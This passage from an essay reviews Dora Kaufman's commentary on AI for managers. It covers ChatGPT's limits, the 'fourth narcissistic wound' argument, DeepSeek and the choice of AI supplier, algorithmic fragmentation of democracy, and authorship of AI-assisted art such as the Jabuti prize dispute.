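A few of the collected columns cover subjects familiar to managers: false news that harms firms, automation in shops, a Google guidebook on AI, and interdisciplinary teams. Kaufman wrote all of them before ChatGPT was released. Her later work, mostly outside the column, deals with generative AI, which made some of these problems larger and raised new ones about suppliers and authorship.

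### Business subjects in the collected columns

A false report can cost a company money before anyone corrects it. If a rumour spreads that a dairy's milk is contaminated, shops may cancel orders the same day, while a laboratory may need a week to clear the milk. Kaufman wrote one column about the effect of false news on businesses, and generative AI has since made such reports easier to produce. Santaella and Kaufman (2024), in *A inteligência artificial generativa como quarta ferida narcísica do humano* (Generative AI as humanity's fourth narcissistic wound), point out that deepfakes used to require specialist skills, but anyone can now make them with the new models. In her 2025 interview with Rodrigues and colleagues, Kaufman cites the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's list of AI's dangers, which includes market manipulation by people who want to influence the economy as well as elections.

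Kaufman placed her column "Benefits and threats of intelligent automation in retail" in the book's part on the data economy, not the part on work, so the threats probably include what shops learn about their customers as well as lost cashier jobs. A supermarket that replaces cashiers with cameras, for example, saves on wages and also records what each shopper picks up and puts back. In the interview, she lists retail among the sectors that widely use facial recognition.

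Google's guidebook is an example of a company writing its own guidance. The column's title doesn't show what Kaufman thinks of it, but elsewhere in the book she concludes that self-regulation has failed. A manager could agree with her and still find the guidebook useful, because design advice can help a team that wants to do well, even if it has no effect on other teams.

The column on interdisciplinary teams fits her view that people from the humanities must help judge AI. In the interview, she says such collaboration can be difficult in the arts. Artists and AI specialists often work together in incubators and residencies, where they have to reconcile different languages and ways of reasoning, then settle who owns the result.

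Kaufman also warns that companies usually notice bias late, when its source is hard to trace and the bias is therefore hard to remove. A company that records its choices of data and labels from the start has a better chance of finding the cause.

### ChatGPT reaches the column

On 6 January 2023, five weeks after ChatGPT's release, Kaufman published a column about it in *Época Negócios* titled "The limitations of the technological sensation of 2023: ChatGPT". Santaella and Kaufman cite this column when they write that generative models still have to overcome the problem of accuracy. They also cite her 19 August 2022 column on the natural language of humans and the mathematical language of machines, so she was already writing about machines and language before ChatGPT made the subject news.

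Santaella and Kaufman take their explanation of how ChatGPT writes from the scientist Stephen Wolfram. The program estimates which word or piece of a word is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats. If a customer asks when a shop opens, it may write "nine" because many shops open at nine, and the sentence will read just as well if this shop opens at ten. Santaella and Kaufman warn that such text is dangerously convincing to an average reader, and that only a specialist can judge how expert it is.

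Investors were less cautious, putting at least US$1.37 billion into 78 generative AI deals in 2022, nearly as much as in the previous five years combined. One of the start-ups, Jasper, reached a value of US$1.5 billion with software that marketing departments use to write blog posts, sales emails and ads.

Santaella and Kaufman say that people still have to try several instructions to get what they want, and then check and edit the result. Their example is Jason Allen, who won a digital art competition in Colorado with an image he generated in Midjourney. The image took him more than 80 hours of work and 900 versions. A company that counts only the minute the software takes to produce a draft will therefore overestimate what it saves.

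Some of their evidence is out of date. They describe a 2020 test in which GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, failed at arithmetic with larger numbers and couldn't handle the question of how many feet fit in a shoe. Current models do far harder mathematics, although they still produce fluent falsehoods.

### A fourth "narcissistic wound"

The main argument of the 2024 paper concerns why ChatGPT caused such an uproar. Santaella and Kaufman start from an article that Sigmund Freud wrote for educated general readers and published in 1917. Freud believed that people direct their love first at themselves and later at others, but always keep some for themselves. He called this remainder narcissism, and thought that humanity as a whole had it too. In his account, scientific research had dealt it three blows:

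- Copernicus showed that the Earth isn't the centre of the universe.
- Darwin showed that humans descend from other animals.
- Psychoanalysis, Freud's own field, showed that people don't fully control or even know their own minds, because much mental activity is unconscious.

Freud thought the last of these hurt most.

The historian Bruce Mazlish had already extended the list in *The Fourth Discontinuity* (1993). He argued that people imagine a gap between themselves and their machines, as they once did between themselves and animals, and that they would have to give up this belief. Santaella and Kaufman say the relevant machines are those that extend the senses and the mind, from the camera to the computer. People could dismiss each as a mere tool that does what humans programmed it to do.

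ChatGPT is harder to dismiss, they argue, because it uses language, which had seemed to belong to humans alone. Image generators caused less alarm a few months earlier because they affected illustrators, designers and other visual professionals, whereas everyone uses language.

The comparison with Freud's examples has a weakness. Copernicus and Darwin established facts that contradicted what people believed about themselves. Santaella and Kaufman say that ChatGPT only simulates human abilities, recombines texts that people wrote and has no autonomy. If so, it has made people feel that machines share our understanding of language without showing that they do. They could answer that Freud was writing about feelings, and that a false belief can also injure people's pride. But then a good explanation of how ChatGPT works should relieve the injury, whereas learning more astronomy doesn't restore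 the belief that the Earth is at the centre.

Another, simpler explanation for some of the uproar is fear of losing work. The paper itself mentions the fear that AI will replace writers, graphic designers and people who fill in forms. A copywriter who expects to lose clients has a reason for alarm unrelated to humanity's place in the universe. Santaella and Kaufman offer no survey or interviews that would separate the two motives.

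The paper is hardest to reconcile with Kaufman's own column. It treats the confident assertion that AI is not intelligent as a defence of human pride, and she had made that assertion in the title about "pure statistics". A joint paper needn't match everything each author has written, and in 2025 she was again arguing that AI doesn't reason as people do. Some people may deny that machines are intelligent out of pride, but they could still be right.

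### DeepSeek and the choice of supplier

Santaella and Kaufman expected generative AI to favour market concentration, because few companies could afford the computing power, expertise and data. They reproduced a chart showing that the most popular models came from six organisations. Kaufman had reason to reconsider in January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1, a free model from the Chinese start-up DeepSeek, appeared to match the best American models at a much lower cost.

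Rodrigues and colleagues asked her how to interpret the rivalry between the United States and China after this release. She first said that DeepSeek had apparently reduced the computing needed to train a model of a given quality and offered smaller versions that run on less powerful devices. By 31 January, she said, developers had put more than 700 models based on R1 and the related model V3 on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and these had about 5 million downloads.

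She then listed reasons for caution. DeepSeek advertised the model as open source but didn't disclose its training data or its full training code. She noted that Meta's Llama models had drawn similar questions. Chinese standards forbid generative AI from producing content that contradicts "core socialist values". She also said that DeepSeek's use of personal data in training broke data protection laws in several countries.

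A Brazilian bank that runs a downloaded model on its own computers can keep its customers' data away from the developer, but it can't find out whose data the model was trained on. Moving the model to Brazil also doesn't necessarily remove political limits that the developer trained into it.

Kaufman thought that R1, if its qualities proved real, could be the first concrete evidence against the belief that progress in AI depends on closed American models and billions of dollars. Other Chinese models soon followed. She saw signs that AI was becoming a commodity, available from many interchangeable suppliers, with no dominant model. Each model seemed best at particular tasks, which could make the market more varied and specialised.

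By late 2026 part of this had happened. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had leading models, and the best models available for download were Chinese. But the leading models were still closed and American.

Similar test scores don't make two models interchangeable. In discussing DeepSeek, Kaufman warned that standardised tests don't always reflect performance in the real world, where bias, ethics and legal compliance also matter.

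Her forecast also combined two outcomes with opposite effects on prices. Suppliers of interchangeable products compete mainly on price, but a supplier whose model is best at a certain task can charge more for it. Both can happen at once if companies buy the cheapest adequate model for routine work and pay more for a particular model for demanding work. Kaufman was right that no single model would prevail, but DeepSeek did less than she thought possible to break the dominance of closed American models.

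### What to delegate, and who agrees on the facts

In August 2025 Kaufman turned from the question of which model to choose to whether to use AI at all. In her essay for SSIR Brasil, she writes that society has to decide whether AI belongs in every field and task, and whether its use in high-risk applications is justified. A hospital that follows this advice would decide which diagnoses it is willing to hand to any system before comparing diagnostic systems.

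She recognizes that human decisions aren't fully transparent either. Intuition, emotion and unconscious motives affect people's decisions, and companies keep secrets for commercial reasons. A loan officer may refuse an application for one reason and sincerely give another. It would therefore be unfair to compare an AI system with an ideal human decision-maker, although an applicant can at least question the officer.

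Much of the essay is about democracy. Kaufman argues that citizens can disagree about solutions as long as they share some facts, and that algorithms weaken this common ground by showing each person a different selection of information. She draws on the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh to list several ways this happens, including messages aimed at particular groups and the promotion of polarising content. Advertisers also target groups this way, so many readers of a business magazine routinely use the techniques she worries about in politics.

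Her figures on trust don't fully support her argument. She cites a January 2025 report in which only 40 per cent of respondents trusted the media, with 69 per cent in Finland and 32 per cent in the United States. Low trust can have many causes, and the gap between Finland and the United States, which use the same large platforms, suggests that technology isn't the only one. Kaufman partly accepts this, since she says that the fragmentation of the American media began before the digital era and that AI amplified it.

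### Creativity and authorship

Creative work was a minor subject in the 2022 book, but Kaufman discussed it at length in the interview, starting with a dispute over the Jabuti, a leading Brazilian literary prize. In 2023 the jury disqualified Vicente Pessôa's illustrations for an edition of *Frankenstein* because he had made them with Midjourney. The organisers said AI-generated work wasn't eligible, though the published rules didn't exclude it.

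Kaufman emphasised Pessôa's part in the work. She said that the pictures came from a long exchange between the illustrator and the software, and that generative AI doesn't make anyone creative, just as an advanced camera doesn't make anyone a photographer. She added that artists have worked with AI for decades. Harold Cohen began developing AARON, a program that draws and paints, at Stanford in 1973, and the Whitney Museum in New York exhibited its work in 2024.

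AARON is an imperfect precedent because Cohen wrote its rules himself, whereas Midjourney's developers trained it on pictures by huge numbers of other people, who might also claim some credit or payment. Kaufman was aware of this problem and, in the same interview, cites Marcus's list, which includes the use of intellectual property without the creators' consent.

She also distinguishes new work from creative work. A generated image is new because it didn't exist before, but she compares these models' output to a big summary of what people have already published. She defines creativity as adding an innovative contribution to what exists. By that definition alone, AlphaGo's unprecedented moves and the recent mathematical proofs would seem to qualify. Her conclusion that creativity remains human therefore also depends on a condition she takes from psychologists who write about AI, that the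 creator must intend to create and that only people give the result meaning and value.

This definition is little help to an advertising agency. A client who wants a poster may not care whether its maker had a creative intention, and an illustrator could still lose the commission to a cheap image that sells the product. Rodrigues and colleagues had asked Kaufman about advertising as well as art, but she answered almost entirely about art.

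In October 2026 she discussed advertising in *Falas WW #64* (2026), a conversation for the Brazilian marketing and media publication Meio & Mensagem. The conversation, titled "Can Brazilian creativity challenge AI?", covers artistic and advertising work, authorship and the challenges for Brazilian culture. It focuses on Brazil, whereas the Jabuti case was the only Brazilian example in her 2025 answer on creativity.

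Her earlier remarks suggest one reason to treat Brazil separately. If generative AI summarises what people have published, and online images come disproportionately from developed countries, a model will have learned less from Brazilian pictures. An agency in Recife that asks for a poster of a local June festival may get a generic country fair. An illustrator who knows the festival can do better, at least until a developer trains a model on their work.
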